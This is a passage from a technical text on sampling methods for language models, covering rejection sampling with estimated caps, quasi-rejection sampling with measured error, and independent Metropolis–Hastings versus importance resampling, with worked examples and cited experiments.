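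Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, use a pilot maximum to make training data. Their reward is the log-odds that a preference model prefers a response to a fixed baseline response, so it has no upper limit. They set λ = 2 (β = 0.5 in their notation), which makes the weight the square of the odds. A response that the preference model favours with probability 0.9 has weight 81, and one at 0.99 has weight 9,801. For each prompt they draw 64 candidates, use the largest reward among them as r_max, accept each candidate with probability exp(λ·(r − r_max)), and keep 8. They remove each accepted candidate and recompute the maximum, so the 8 are distinct. They draw the candidates at temperature 0.7 from the 40 likeliest tokens at each step and don't correct the weights for this, so they tilt the model's distribution under those settings,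 not its full distribution.

As λ grows, the probability of accepting anything but the top candidate falls to zero, and the procedure becomes best-of-N. Liu and colleagues point out that many papers on training from human feedback, including the one on Meta's Llama 2 models, call best-of-N "rejection sampling". Liu and colleagues describe the acceptance test correctly in their main text, but the Python listing in their appendix reverses the comparison. It accepts a candidate when u is at least exp(λ·(r − r_max)), so it never accepts the best remaining one.

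A cap can also improve as sampling proceeds. Caffo, Booth and Davison (2002), in *Empirical supremum rejection sampling*, start with a low cap, test each draw against the current cap, and then raise the cap if the draw's weight exceeds it. They compare this with an ideal sampler that knows the true cap and uses the same draws and random numbers. They assume that the proposal can produce everything in the target and that some x attains a finite maximum weight. For discrete targets, which include texts, the two samplers then differ on only finitely many outputs. Averages over the outputs also converge to the right values, with the same limiting error as averages over exact samples.

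The proof also bounds the number of wrong outputs. Once the sampler has drawn a text with the largest weight, its cap is right and the errors stop, so the expected number of wrong outputs is at most one over the proposal's total probability of producing such a text. In the menu example, this bound is 1/0.05 = 20. In the one-in-10,000 example it is 10,000, and it is nearly reached because the cap stays at 1 until the first rare text appears, so about 10,000 outputs come straight from the base model. If only one particular 100-token text has the largest weight, the bound may be astronomically large.

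Caffo and colleagues also ran simulations on a small statistical model whose true cap they knew. With a good proposal (acceptance rate above 85%), 3% of decisions were wrong acceptances in runs of 10 draws, and almost none were in runs of 100. With a poor proposal (acceptance rate 2%), 33% and 7% were. They then raised the cap to an upper confidence limit, extrapolated from the gap between the two largest log weights. This reduced the poor proposal's errors to 10% and 1%, but with the good proposal, 23% of decisions at 10 draws became needless rejections. The extrapolation assumes that the weight varies smoothly around a single peak, which is hard to justify for texts. They also offer a test for a missing maximum, which looks for a few disproportionately large gaps among the top 21 or so log weights.

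Their method suits a long run from one target, and they warn against using it to draw a single sample. This restriction is awkward for language models because each prompt has its own target and largest weight, and a user often wants one answer per prompt. A user who can wait for a whole batch can improve the method by storing the weight and the random number u for every draw, then retesting all the draws at the end against the largest weight seen. In the one-in-10,000 example, the retest would discard nearly all of the 10,000 ordinary texts accepted before the first rare one, but it can't help if no rare text appears.

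An experimenter can also make the target small enough to search completely. *Uniform Race* (2026) compares samplers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and replaces the model's distribution with a fixed collection of responses to each problem. Scoring the whole collection reveals the largest weight, so rejection is exact for that restricted target. In quasi-rejection sampling, users instead deliberately set the cap below the largest weight and measure the resulting error.

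### What a limit on draws does

Any real program stops after some number of draws, and this can make exact sampling impossible even with a perfect cap. Block and Polyanskiy prove that if a program returns one of n draws from q, its probability of returning any given text is at most n times that text's probability under q, however it chooses among the draws. In the menu example, a program limited to three draws can return D at most 15% of the time, but the target requires 19%. Four draws are also too few, because only 18.5% of four-draw batches contain a D.

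What the program returns when it runs out decides what distribution it samples from. Many return the last draw whether or not it passed the test. Bauer and Mnih (2018), in *Resampled Priors for Variational Autoencoders*, work out the result. If the acceptance rate is A = Z/β and the program always accepts the T-th draw, its output distribution is the mixture

(1 − α)·p + α·q, with α = (1 − A)^(T−1),

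and the mean number of draws falls from 1/A to (1 − (1 − A)^T)/A. The total variation distance from the target is α times the distance between p and q. On the menu, a limit of 4 gives α = 0.40 and a distance of 0.11, at 2.7 draws per output. A limit of 10 gives α = 0.065 and a distance of 0.018, at 3.6 draws. Under a hard constraint, some outputs will simply break the rule. With a limit of 1,000 draws, about a tenth of the "amazing" texts would not contain the word.

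Bauer and Mnih used a limit of 100 in image models and report acceptance rates of about 1.1% to 2.3%. According to the formula, between a tenth and a third of the outputs at those rates are plain draws from the proposal. This does little harm because they train the acceptance function with the mixture as their model. *Energy-Inspired Models* (Lawson, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) does the same for several samplers, training the distribution each one actually produces. Someone who has fixed p in advance can't do that, so for them α is an uncorrected error.

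The error depends on the fallback. The algorithm Huang and colleagues analyse returns one extra, untested draw, which pulls the output towards the base model. In their experiments, which allow up to 8,192 draws, the program instead falls back to best-of-N, which pulls the output towards the highest rewards. They were trying to raise accuracy on test questions, and either fallback may be acceptable for that purpose. A user who wants samples from p should at least record which outputs came from the fallback.

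The remaining option is to return nothing. Every text the program returns is then an exact sample from its prompt's target, but the answered prompts are skewed toward those with high acceptance rates. With a limit of T draws, a prompt with acceptance rate A gets an answer with probability 1 − (1 − A)^T. Suppose half the prompts have an acceptance rate of 50% and half have 1%. With a limit of 100 draws, the program answers nearly all of the first group and 63% of the second, so hard prompts make up 39% of the answered set instead of 50%. With a limit of 10, they make up 9%. A fine-tuning set or an average score built from these answers will mostly reflect the easy prompts.

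For reward tilts, the skew depends on the cap as well as the prompt. With one cap of 8 for every prompt and a limit of four draws, a prompt whose answers all have reward 3 always gets an answer. A prompt whose answers all have reward 0 gets one only 41% of the time, even though its target distribution is the same as the base model's. The prompts on which the base model does worst therefore drop out most often. A separate cap for each prompt removes this skew, but prompts with rare, high-reward answers will still drop out often.

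Weighting each answered prompt by 1/(1 − (1 − A)^T) corrects the averages if A is known well enough. In the example with a limit of 100, each answered hard prompt would count 1.58 times. The correction is noisy when A·T is small, because a few answered prompts then represent many unanswered ones. It also can't account for a prompt that no text satisfies. It is usually better to spend more draws on the unanswered prompts and report how many remain.

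## Quasi-rejection sampling: accepting a measured error for speed

Exact rejection needs a cap at least as large as every importance weight, and that cap can be unknown, impractically large or nonexistent. Quasi-rejection sampling (QRS) works with any positive cap β, but introduces an error in the output, which the user can estimate before sampling. Eikema and colleagues introduced the method in a 2021 workshop paper, and *An Approximate Sampler for Energy-Based Models with Divergence Diagnostics* (Eikema, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2022) gives the full account.

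The program draws a text x from q and accepts it with probability

min(1, P(x)/(β·q(x))) = min(1, w(x)/β).

QRS applies the same test as exact rejection sampling to a text whose weight is at most β, and always accepts a text with a larger weight. A text with a larger weight would need an acceptance probability above 1 to appear as often as it should, so QRS returns it too rarely and other texts too often. Huang and colleagues write their acceptance test in the same form, but they set the cap to the largest weight their χ² target allows, so no weight exceeds it.

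### The output distribution

On any one draw, the probability of drawing x and then accepting it is

q(x)·min(1, P(x)/(β·q(x))) = min(P(x), β·q(x))/β.

Let P_β(x) = min(P(x), β·q(x)), and let Z_β be its sum over all texts. Each draw from q produces x and is accepted with probability P_β(x)/β, so the acceptance rate is Z_β/β and the accepted texts have distribution p_β(x) = P_β(x)/Z_β. The accepted texts are independent because the draws are independent.

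With the base model as proposal, the weights on the four-response menu are 1, 2, 4 and 8. A cap of 4 leaves the scores of A, B and C at 0.50, 0.60 and 0.60 and cuts D's from 0.40 to 4 × 0.05 = 0.20. Z_β is then 1.9, so the acceptance rate is 1.9/4 = 0.475, against 0.2625 for exact rejection. The output shares are 0.263, 0.316, 0.316 and 0.105, so D appears about half as often as it should.

If the cap β is at or below the smallest weight, the sampler accepts every draw and its output follows the proposal distribution. Under a hard constraint, invalid texts have a score of zero, so they are never accepted, whatever the cap. As β shrinks towards zero, the output distribution approaches the proposal with its invalid texts removed.

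QRS can't speed up constrained sampling when the proposal is the base model itself, because any cap up to 1 then gives exact samples at the same acceptance rate, Z. A speedup requires a proposal that satisfies the constraint more often.

### How far the output is from the target

The total variation distance between p and p_β is at most the target's probability of producing a text with a weight above the cap:

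TVD(p, p_β) ≤ 1 − p(w(x) ≤ β).

Probabilities sum to 1, so the probability some texts gain in going from p to p_β equals the probability others lose, and the TVD is the total loss. A text under the cap keeps its score P(x). Capping can only lower scores, so Z_β is no larger than Z, and dividing P(x) by Z_β gives a probability of at least p(x). Only texts over the cap can therefore lose probability, and each can lose at most p(x), so the TVD is at most the total probability that p gives to those texts.

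The bound shrinks to zero as β grows, even when the weights have no upper limit. For any small ε, some finite set of texts holds all but ε of the target's probability. Setting β to the largest weight in that set leaves at most ε of the probability on texts whose weights exceed β. This argument requires that q can produce every text that p can. Otherwise, the error levels off at the target's total probability for the texts that q never produces.

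Only D exceeds a cap of 4, so the bound is D's target probability, 0.190. The actual distance is 0.085, because QRS still returns D in 10.5% of outputs. A sampler that rejected every text over the cap would have an error of exactly 0.190 and accept fewer draws (1.7/4 = 0.425). Block and Polyanskiy use that cruder sampler in their proofs, where a simple bound is enough.

The exact distance also has a short formula. Let m = β/Z_β be the mean number of draws per output. Then p_β(x) is the smaller of P(x)/Z_β, which is at least p(x), and m·q(x). A text loses probability only if p(x) is greater than m·q(x), and it loses the difference, so

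TVD(p, p_β) = sum over all x of max(0, p(x) − m·q(x)).

For a cap of 4, m is 2.105, and D's loss is 0.190 − 2.105 × 0.05 = 0.085. Raising the cap raises m, so the distance never increases. Eikema and colleagues prove the same for every f-divergence between p and p_β, including KL in both directions.

| Cap β | Acceptance rate | Mean draws per output | TVD | Bound on TVD | KL(p‖p_β), nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
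| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.276 | 0.762 | 0.248 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.3 | 0.210 | 0.476 | 0.126 |
| 4 | 0.475 | 2.1 | 0.085 | 0.190 | 0.032 |
| 8 | 0.2625 | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula also shows that QRS achieves the smallest TVD possible for its mean number of draws, among programs that must return one of the texts they drew. By Block and Polyanskiy's limit, a program making n draws returns any text x with probability at most n·q(x). If the stopping point can depend on the draws, the same limit holds with n replaced by the mean number of draws m, because the program must draw x to return it and draws x m·q(x) times on average. Its probability of returning x therefore falls short of p(x) by at least p(x) − m·q(x) whenever that difference is positive, and QRS falls short by exactly this much.

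QRS therefore beats the common practice of running exact rejection up to a fixed number of draws and then accepting the last one unconditionally. In the menu example, stopping at the fourth draw gave a TVD of 0.11 at a mean of 2.7 draws per output, while QRS with a cap of about 5.3 gave 0.056 at the same mean. Stopping at the tenth draw gave 0.018 at a mean of 3.6 draws, while QRS with a cap of about 7.5 gave 0.009.

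The speedup from accepting a given error depends on where the target's probability is concentrated. In the earlier one-in-10,000 example, the rare texts hold 69% of the target's probability, and exact rejection needs about 6,900 draws per output. Each additional draw per output lowers the TVD of QRS by only 0.0001, so reaching a TVD of 0.1 still takes about 5,900 draws. A low cap is nearly useless in this example, since with a cap of 100, each output takes 99 draws on average and 99% of outputs are still ordinary texts.

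### Estimating the error before sampling

The acceptance rate and the divergences are all averages over draws from q, so one pilot sample supplies every one of them. Let w₁, …, w_N be the weights of the pilot draws. The target's probability for a text divided by the proposal's is w/Z, and the QRS output's probability divided by the proposal's is min(w, β)/Z_β. Substituting these ratios into the definitions of TVD and KL divergence gives the estimators:

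- Ẑ = mean of w_i
- Ẑ_β = mean of min(w_i, β)
- acceptance rate ≈ Ẑ_β/β
- TVD(p, p_β) ≈ ½ · mean of |w_i/Ẑ − min(w_i, β)/Ẑ_β|
- KL(p‖p_β) ≈ log(Ẑ_β/Ẑ) + mean of (w_i/Ẑ)·log(w_i/min(w_i, β))

A draw with weight zero adds nothing to the KL average. The bound on the TVD can also be estimated, as the share of the total pilot weight that belongs to draws whose weights exceed the cap.

In the earlier pilot of 100 menu draws (50 A's, 30 B's, 15 C's and 5 D's), Ẑ is 2.1, and a cap of 4 gives Ẑ_β = 1.9. Each A contributes |1/2.1 − 1/1.9| = 0.050 to the TVD sum, each B 0.100, each C 0.201 and each D 1.704. The sum over all 100 draws is 17.04, so the TVD estimate, which is half the mean, is 0.085. In the KL estimate, only the D's have a nonzero logarithm. They contribute 0.05 × (8/2.1) × log 2 = 0.132, and adding log(1.9/2.1) = −0.100 gives a KL estimate of 0.032.

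The same 100 weights serve for every cap, so a user can plot error against acceptance rate and choose a cap before running the sampler. The user can also estimate the average of any feature under p_β by weighting each pilot draw by min(w_i, β). At a cap of 4, the estimated mean reward is 1.26, compared with 1.43 under the target and 0.75 under the base model.

These estimates are possible because we can estimate the probability that QRS outputs a text x by computing P_β(x) exactly and dividing it by an estimate of Z_β. There is no such formula for a Markov chain, since the probability that it ends at a particular text depends on all the paths that lead there.

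Some of the estimates are also more reliable than others. The capped weights lie between 0 and β, so the variance of Ẑ_β is at most β²/(4N) for any proposal and target. The estimated acceptance rate is an average of numbers between 0 and 1, so its standard error is at most √(A(1 − A)/N), where A is the true rate. With a million draws and A = 0.001, that is about 3% of A. Ẑ has no such guarantee when the weights are unbounded, and both divergence estimates depend on it. If the pilot misses the texts with the largest weights, the estimated error can be close to zero while the true error is large.

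### A target that exact rejection cannot reach

The simplest test of the method uses the earlier pair of Poisson distributions, a target with mean 11 and a proposal with mean 10. The weight of a count x is 1.1ˣ/e, which has no upper limit.

Eikema's doctoral thesis, *A Sampling-Based Exploration of Neural Text Generation Models* (2026), which has a chapter based on the journal paper, describes ten independent runs of 10,000 draws each. At a cap of 3.5, QRS accepts about 30% of draws and the estimated TVD is around 10⁻⁴. The TVD is this small because only counts of 24 or more have weights above 3.5, and the target produces them about 0.05% of the time. Some higher counts have weights a hundred times larger, but the target almost never produces them.

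The true divergences are computable in this case, so we can also check the estimators against them. Eikema fixed the cap at 2 and repeated the estimates 1,000 times at each of several pilot sizes from 100 to a million. Even with 100 draws, the bias was tiny and the spread was small, and the spread shrank quickly with more draws. This is an easy test, though, because the KL divergence from the target to the proposal is only 0.048 nats, so the pilot is unlikely to miss anything important. Language models are usually much further from their targets.

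### Biographies of scientists, half of them about women

The main experiment on text uses a version of GPT-2 small fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies. The target is the distribution closest to this model in which every biography is about a scientist and half are about women. One simple classifier detects women by comparing the numbers of female and male pronouns, and another detects scientists by checking for at least one word from a list associated with science. Among the fine-tuned model's biographies, 1.8% are about scientists, 7.5% are about women, and 0.14% are about women scientists.

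The proposal is a copy of the model that Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned towards this target. It partly meets the target, with 69% scientists and 27% women. Its TVD from the target is 0.70, and the KL divergence from the target to the proposal is 2.28 nats. Eikema estimated the divergences from a million proposal draws and measured the shares of women and scientists on QRS outputs in ten separate runs.

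| Acceptance rate | About women | About scientists | TVD from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (proposal alone) | 27.3% | 69.1% | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | 44.2% | 99.7% | 0.37 |
| 0.001 | 49.4% | 99.8% | 0.012 |

At an acceptance rate of 0.1, QRS removes nearly all the biographies that aren't about scientists and most of the gender imbalance, but more than a third of the probability is still misplaced, as measured by TVD. Both features can be almost right at such a high TVD because the TVD covers the whole distribution. At 0.01, QRS produces 48.4% women at a TVD of about 0.1. At 0.001, the TVD is close to zero, but its standard deviation of 0.0055 is nearly half the estimate, so the estimate is reliable only as an order of magnitude.

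In the workshop paper, Eikema and colleagues drew 50,000 outputs at each of three acceptance rates, and the feature averages closely matched the pilot's predictions. The outputs match some targets so closely that a small error in the tilt strengths λ becomes visible. The numerical search for λ is only approximate, so even a perfect sampler would slightly miss the intended share of women.

At an acceptance rate of 0.1, the workshop paper reported a TVD of 0.27, while the thesis reports 0.37. The thesis gives a standard deviation of only 0.005, estimated with a bootstrap that resamples the million draws already collected. This measures how much the estimate would vary between similar pilots, but it doesn't account for texts the pilot missed or changes in the set-up. The later figure, from the thesis, is the better choice for a reader who wants one number.

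### When exact sampling is cheaper

A low acceptance rate can make QRS slower than exact rejection from the base model. In the biography task the features are binary, so the largest weight is known when the base model is the proposal, and Eikema gives it as 304,868. Z is about 800, so exact rejection accepts about 0.26% of draws. Women scientists must make up half of the output but are only 0.14% of the base model's draws, so the acceptance rate can't exceed 0.28%, which is close to this estimate.

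At an acceptance rate of 0.001, QRS takes 1,000 draws per output, more than twice as many as rejection sampling from the base model, and its samples are still approximate. At 0.01 it takes 100 draws and has a TVD of 0.1, so it is substantially faster if that error is acceptable. The saving in compute is somewhat smaller than the saving in draws, because each draw from the fine-tuned proposal needs an extra pass through the base model to compute a(x), whereas draws from the base model need only the two classifiers.

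QRS offers no advantage for an easier target, where the only requirement is that half the biographies be about women. Exact rejection from the base model accepts 15% of draws, twice the 7.5% of its biographies that are about women. With a proposal fine-tuned for this requirement, QRS accepts about 10% of draws and has a TVD of 0.02. When the biographies must also all be about sports, QRS has a TVD of about 0.1 at an acceptance rate of 7%.

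The known cap also bounds the error of Ẑ. With the base model as proposal and a million draws, the standard error is at most 152, or about 19% of Z. The pilot from the fine-tuned proposal gives a standard deviation of only 9, but without a guarantee. QRS often involves this trade-off, because a proposal close to the target gives much better estimates in practice, but nobody can prove that its weights are bounded.

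These acceptance rates come from short biographies generated by a small model, GPT-2 small, and would not carry over to the long answers of current chatbots. The weights generally spread out as texts get longer, so a given cap cuts off more of the target. Eikema and colleagues also tried the method on sentences containing "Wikileaks" and on paraphrases, again with small models.

### Choosing the cap

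The cap β has no meaning on its own, because doubling every score P(x) doubles every weight. In the biography experiment, β ranges from about 7,000 at an acceptance rate of 0.08 to about 640,000 at 0.0013. It is easier to choose an acceptance rate, or equivalently a number of draws per output, and compute the β that gives it.

Eikema's thesis contains a fast way to do this from a pilot. If β equals one of the pilot weights, the estimated acceptance rate is

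[(sum of the weights up to β)/β + number of weights above β] / N.

After sorting the weights, a program can compute this for every possible cap in one pass by keeping a running total. In the pilot of 100 menu draws, a cap of 4 gives (50 + 60 + 60)/4 = 42.5 acceptances plus the 5 D's, or 47.5 in 100. A user who wants an acceptance rate of 0.4 needs a cap of about 4.86, which gives a TVD of 0.065.

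The workshop paper has a variant that finds the cap while sampling. The user sets a minimum acceptance rate, and the program raises the cap β as far as that minimum allows. For each draw, it stores w/u, the weight divided by the uniform random number used in the acceptance test. A draw passes the test at cap β exactly when w/u is greater than β, so the program can retest old draws at a higher cap without new random numbers.

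The procedure starts with a cap of zero and an empty batch. For each new draw, it does the following:

1. It finds the highest cap at which the required share of all draws so far would still pass.
2. It raises β to that level or to the weight of the new draw, whichever is lower, if the result is above the current β.
3. It removes from the batch every stored draw that fails at the new cap.
4. It adds the new draw to the batch if that draw passes.

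The program stops when the batch is large enough. β never exceeds the largest weight seen, so the program doesn't waste draws on a higher cap than the observed weights require.

Suppose five draws from the menu are A, B, A, C and D, with random numbers 0.3, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9, so the values of w/u are 3.3, 2.5, 1.7, 8 and 8.9. At a cap of 2, four of the five draws are accepted. At a cap of 4, only C and D are. A minimum acceptance rate of 40% requires at least two accepted draws, so the cap can be any value below 8.

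The description here is safer to implement from than the published one, which contains two errors. One sentence in the appendix reverses the test, keeping a draw when w/u does not exceed the cap. The pseudo-code also takes the percentile from the wrong end of the sorted list, so with a minimum acceptance rate of 10%, it would return the cap that 90% of draws pass.

Another weakness of this variant is that β can rise but never fall. The estimate of the highest allowed cap is very rough after only a few draws. If it is too high when a heavy text arrives, β can rise too far and stay there, and the acceptance rate can be below the minimum. The final cap also depends on the same draws it filters, so the outputs aren't quite independent, although this matters little in a large batch. A separate pilot with a fixed cap avoids both problems.

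### One target or many prompts

The biography experiment has one target, so one pilot can be used for any number of outputs. A million pilot draws take as much computation as producing 100,000 outputs at an acceptance rate of 0.1, which is reasonable for building a large dataset. A chatbot has a new target for every prompt, so it can't spread the computation this way.

Using the same cap for every prompt takes little compute, but the error then varies between prompts in a way the user can't see. Suppose the cap is 4 and an answer with reward r has weight 2^r. If all of a prompt's answers have reward 3, every draw passes and the output is exact. If another prompt's answers are split equally between reward 3 and reward 6, every draw still passes, but the target gives the better answers 89% of the probability and the sampler gives them 50%, a TVD of 0.39. Fixing the acceptance rate instead of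 the cap would work better here. At a rate of 0.475, both prompts can have exact samples, because exact rejection accepts 56% of draws on the second prompt.

Setting an acceptance rate for each prompt requires a pilot for each one, but the program can reuse the pilot draws as candidates by storing w/u, as in the variant above. A small pilot then gives an approximate answer and a rough estimate of its error with little extra computation. For a prompt with rare, high-reward answers, the estimate will usually understate the error.

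## Independent Metropolis–Hastings and importance resampling

A program that answers many prompts often has a fixed budget, say 16 candidates per prompt, and must return one text each time. Rejection methods suit this poorly because they need an upper bound on the importance weights and may reject all 16 candidates. Independent Metropolis–Hastings (IMH) and importance resampling need only the candidates and their weights, and they always return a text. For any finite number of candidates N, the output generally follows the target distribution only approximately.

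### Two ways to choose one of N candidates

IMH is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method. Such methods move from one sample to the next by random steps, chosen so that the distribution of the current sample approaches the target. Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues published the original algorithm in 1953, and W. K. Hastings generalised it in 1970. Most versions propose a small change to the current sample. The independent version proposes a fresh draw from q that has nothing to do with the current text. With a budget of N candidates, it works as follows:

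1. Draw x₁, …, x_N from q and compute their weights.
2. Make x₁ the current text.
3. Go through the other candidates in order, replacing the current text x with the candidate x′ with probability min(1, w(x′)/w(x)).
4. Return the text that is current at the end.

The program can generate all the candidates in parallel, since only the final accept/reject steps must run in sequence, and they take little compute. For a reward tilt with the base model as proposal, the ratio w(x′)/w(x) is exp(λ·(r(x′) − r(x))). A candidate with a higher reward always replaces the current text, and at λ = log 2 a candidate one point lower replaces it half the time.

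The rule compares p(x′)/q(x′) with p(x)/q(x). Each of these is a weight divided by Z, so Z cancels from their ratio. To see that the rule has the right target, suppose the current text already follows p. The probability of being at x and moving to a different text x′ is then

p(x) · q(x′) · min(1, w(x′)/w(x)) = q(x) · q(x′) · min(w(x), w(x′)) / Z.

Swapping x and x′ leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so the chain moves from x to x′ as often as from x′ to x, and p is preserved. The same argument works for any target we can score up to a constant, including powers of the base model.

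Under a hard constraint, the chain has to start from a valid text, because the acceptance ratio is undefined when the current weight is zero. If the proposal is the base model, all valid texts have equal weight, so the chain accepts every valid candidate and ends at the last one, which is an exact sample.

Importance resampling, which Donald Rubin described in 1987, draws the same N candidates and returns candidate i with probability w(x_i)/[w(x₁) + … + w(x_N)]. Z cancels here too, since it would divide every term. If the proposal is the base model and the target is a reward tilt, the probabilities are proportional to exp(λ·r(x_i)). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) calls this method soft best-of-n. At λ = 0 it returns a random candidate, which is a sample from the base model. As λ → ∞ it always returns the highest-reward candidate, which is ordinary best-of-N. IMH has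 the same limit, since it stops accepting candidates with lower rewards.

### Two candidates on the menu

Response D illustrates how the three rules differ with the four-response menu, λ = log 2 and two candidates. Its probability is 0.190 under the target and 0.05 under the base model.

- IMH ends at D if the first candidate is not D and the second is (0.95 × 0.05), or if the first is D and the chain stays there (0.05 × 0.7875). The total is 0.087.
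- Resampling picks D over A with probability 8/9, over B with 4/5 and over C with 2/3. Weighting these by how often each pair occurs, and adding the pairs with two D's, gives 0.081.
- Best-of-2 returns D whenever it appears, with probability 1 − 0.95² = 0.098.

The same calculation for all four responses, and for larger budgets, gives the following total variation distances from the target.

| Candidates N | IMH | Importance resampling | Best-of-N |
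|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.276 | 0.276 | 0.276 |
| 2 | 0.164 | 0.188 | 0.116 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.161 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.111 | 0.181 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.048 | 0.416 |

At N = 2, best-of-N is the closest of the three rules to the target, but this is a coincidence of the numbers in this example. With two candidates, every rule returns D too rarely, and always taking the higher reward partly makes up for that. With more candidates, best-of-N overshoots and approaches always returning D, which is at a distance of 0.81 from the target. Best-of-N has no λ, so N sets both the amount of computation and the strength of the tilt, and more computation strengthens the tilt instead of making the sample more accurate.

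### How fast the error falls

IMH's error falls geometrically when the weights are bounded. Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026), in *Metropolis–Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, give a short proof. Let β be the largest weight. Whatever the current text is, the chance that the next step takes the chain to x′ is at least q(x′)·w(x′)/β, which equals (Z/β)·p(x′). Each step therefore includes, with probability Z/β, a fresh draw from the target. The other outcomes cannot increase the distance, so each step multiplies the TVD by at most 1 − Z/β. The first candidate comes from q, whose own distance from p is at most 1 − Z/β, and so after N candidates

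TVD ≤ (1 − Z/β)^N.

Eikema and colleagues quote the bound with an extra factor of 2, which is correct but twice as large as necessary when TVD is defined as half the summed absolute difference. In the menu example with ten candidates, the bound without that factor is 0.7375¹⁰ = 0.048, and the actual distance is 0.009.

The bound (1 − Z/β)^N is also the probability that exact rejection, with a perfect cap, would reject all N candidates. IMH has the same guarantee but doesn't require the cap. Kurennoy and colleagues prove that no rule for choosing one of N candidates has a smaller worst-case TVD across all problems with the same Z/β, even if the rule can use complete knowledge of the target and proposal. If the weights are unbounded, the chain still converges to p as long as q can produce every text that p can, but this geometric bound no longer applies.

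Resampling converges more slowly because it is biased against high-weight texts. It selects each candidate with probability equal to its weight divided by a total that includes that weight, so a high-weight candidate is chosen less often than its weight warrants. This bias shrinks roughly as 1/N. On the menu, the TVD is about 0.48/N for large N, so resampling needs about 50 candidates to match IMH with ten.

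*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* shows that if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence from the target to the output is at most sinh²(λ/2)/N, where N is the number of candidates and λ is the tilt strength (the inverse of the paper's λ, which is a temperature). With 16 candidates, the divergence is below 0.1 nats for any λ up to about 2. The paper also gives a proof that no rate better than 1/N is possible in general, but Kurennoy and colleagues found an error in the proof. With two equally likely responses, one of which has twice the weight of the other, the divergence falls as 4/(81N²). It also falls faster than 1/N in the menu example, where doubling N from 2 to 4 cuts it by a factor of three, from 0.102 to 0.034 nats.

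### Why IMH is never further from the target than resampling

The table's first two columns are an instance of a theorem by Kurennoy and colleagues. For every N and every f-divergence, the output distribution of IMH is at least as close to the target as that of resampling from the same number of candidates. It is strictly closer for TVD and for KL in both directions whenever N is at least 2 and the proposal differs from the target. They assume that the set of possible texts is finite and all weights are positive, so under a hard constraint the theorem applies only to candidates that have already passed the check.

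Two candidates are enough to show where the difference comes from. Suppose the lighter one has ρ times the weight of the heavier, with ρ < 1. Resampling returns the lighter one with probability ρ/(1 + ρ). IMH returns it only if it comes second, which has probability 1/2, and the chain then accepts it, which has probability ρ. The overall probability is ρ/2, which is always less than ρ/(1 + ρ). For A and C on the menu, ρ is 1/4, so the probability is 1/5 with resampling and 1/8 with IMH.

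For larger N, the proof gives each candidate a key w/u, where u is a uniform random number drawn separately for each candidate. Returning the candidate with the largest key produces the same output distribution as running the chain. The variant of QRS that adjusts its cap while sampling stores the same key for each draw, so IMH is equivalent to raising that cap until only one of the N candidates is still accepted. The keys also make it easy to split sampling across machines. Each machine keeps only its largest key and the matching candidate, and the output is the candidate with the largest key overall.

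Importance resampling also uses keys, with −log(1 − u) in place of u. If both methods use the same random numbers, IMH's choice has the larger weight whenever the two choose different candidates. IMH therefore tends to return texts with larger weights.

Returning heavier texts is an improvement only if IMH does not overshoot the target as best-of-N does, which the other half of the proof shows. Given that the winning key is t, the output of IMH is an exact sample from the target restricted to texts with weights up to t. This restriction can remove heavy texts but never makes them more likely relative to lighter ones. IMH therefore returns heavy texts too rarely compared with the target, and resampling is biased even further towards light ones. Because f is convex, this ordering of the weights implies an ordering of the divergences.

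Kurennoy and colleagues developed the theorem to combine several fine-tuned versions of one model, such as one trained for accuracy and one for brevity, without further training. Their target is a weighted geometric average of the models' probabilities for whole responses. Their proposal averages the next-token probabilities in the same way and rescales them at each step. The product of the rescaling factors is the importance weight, much as the product of the α's corrects a token-deleting sampler. The proof uses only the weights, so it also covers reward tilts. Anyone using soft best-of-N can replace the final random choice with the IMH rule and, without generating more text, get a distribution at least as close to the tilted target.

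Kurennoy and colleagues prove that any rule that uses only the weights and does better than IMH on one problem must do worse on another, as measured by TVD or by KL in either direction. Other rules can still beat IMH on particular problems, as best-of-2 did on the menu, and they give an example in which choosing in proportion to the squared weights also beats it.

The number of candidates must also be chosen without looking at them. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the proposal and have weights ½ and 1, so that their target probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3. A program that stops if the first candidate is the lower-weight response, and otherwise runs one IMH step, returns the lower-weight response 5/8 of the time, which is further from the target of 1/3 than the proposal's 1/2.

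### How large the difference is in practice

Kurennoy and colleagues measured the exact error on problems small enough to enumerate, with three random models over a four-token vocabulary and texts of 3 to 10 tokens. In five settings, the first IMH step removed 70% to 95% of the average KL divergence between the proposal and the target. In three of the five, IMH with 9 candidates had a lower average divergence than resampling with 51. IMH did worst when the component models were sharply peaked and so disagreed strongly about which tokens were likely. In that setting, the average divergence was still 0.18 nats after one step, down from 0.60.

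They also tested a rule that always returns the highest-weighted of nine candidates. In two of three problems, its output distribution was further from the target than the uncorrected proposal was. In one of these, the TVD rose from 0.24 to 0.47, while IMH reduced it to 0.001. Best-of-N overshot in the same way on the menu, using rewards instead of importance weights.

IMH's advantage over resampling is much harder to see with a real model. Kurennoy and colleagues combined an accuracy-trained and a brevity-trained version of Gemma-4-E2B, a small open model, on the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. With three candidates, IMH raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.2 percentage points over a single draw and shortened the answers by 11 to 26 tokens. Resampling did almost equally well. Accuracy never differed by more than 0.14 percentage points between the two methods, and the confidence intervals for the difference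 included zero.

Accuracy is a poor measure of distance from the target, though. With 17 candidates, a majority vote over the final answers was 1.2 to 1.6 points more accurate than IMH, although it isn't designed to sample from the target. Exact distances are infeasible to compute for full answers, so the researchers compared the methods on continuations of up to four tokens, restricted to the eight most likely tokens at each step. Halfway through an answer, with the two models weighted equally, IMH with two candidates removed 97% of the average KL divergence, compared with 76% for resampling. But the divergence started at only 0.0013 nats, so both methods were nearly exact.

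Neither rule can return a text outside its candidates. In the earlier example, where one text in 10,000 has a large reward, a batch of 16 contains such a text 0.16% of the time, but these texts should make up 69% of outputs under the target. For long answers, this limit matters far more than the choice between IMH and resampling, and the number of candidates needed can grow exponentially with length.

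### Long chains and repeated texts

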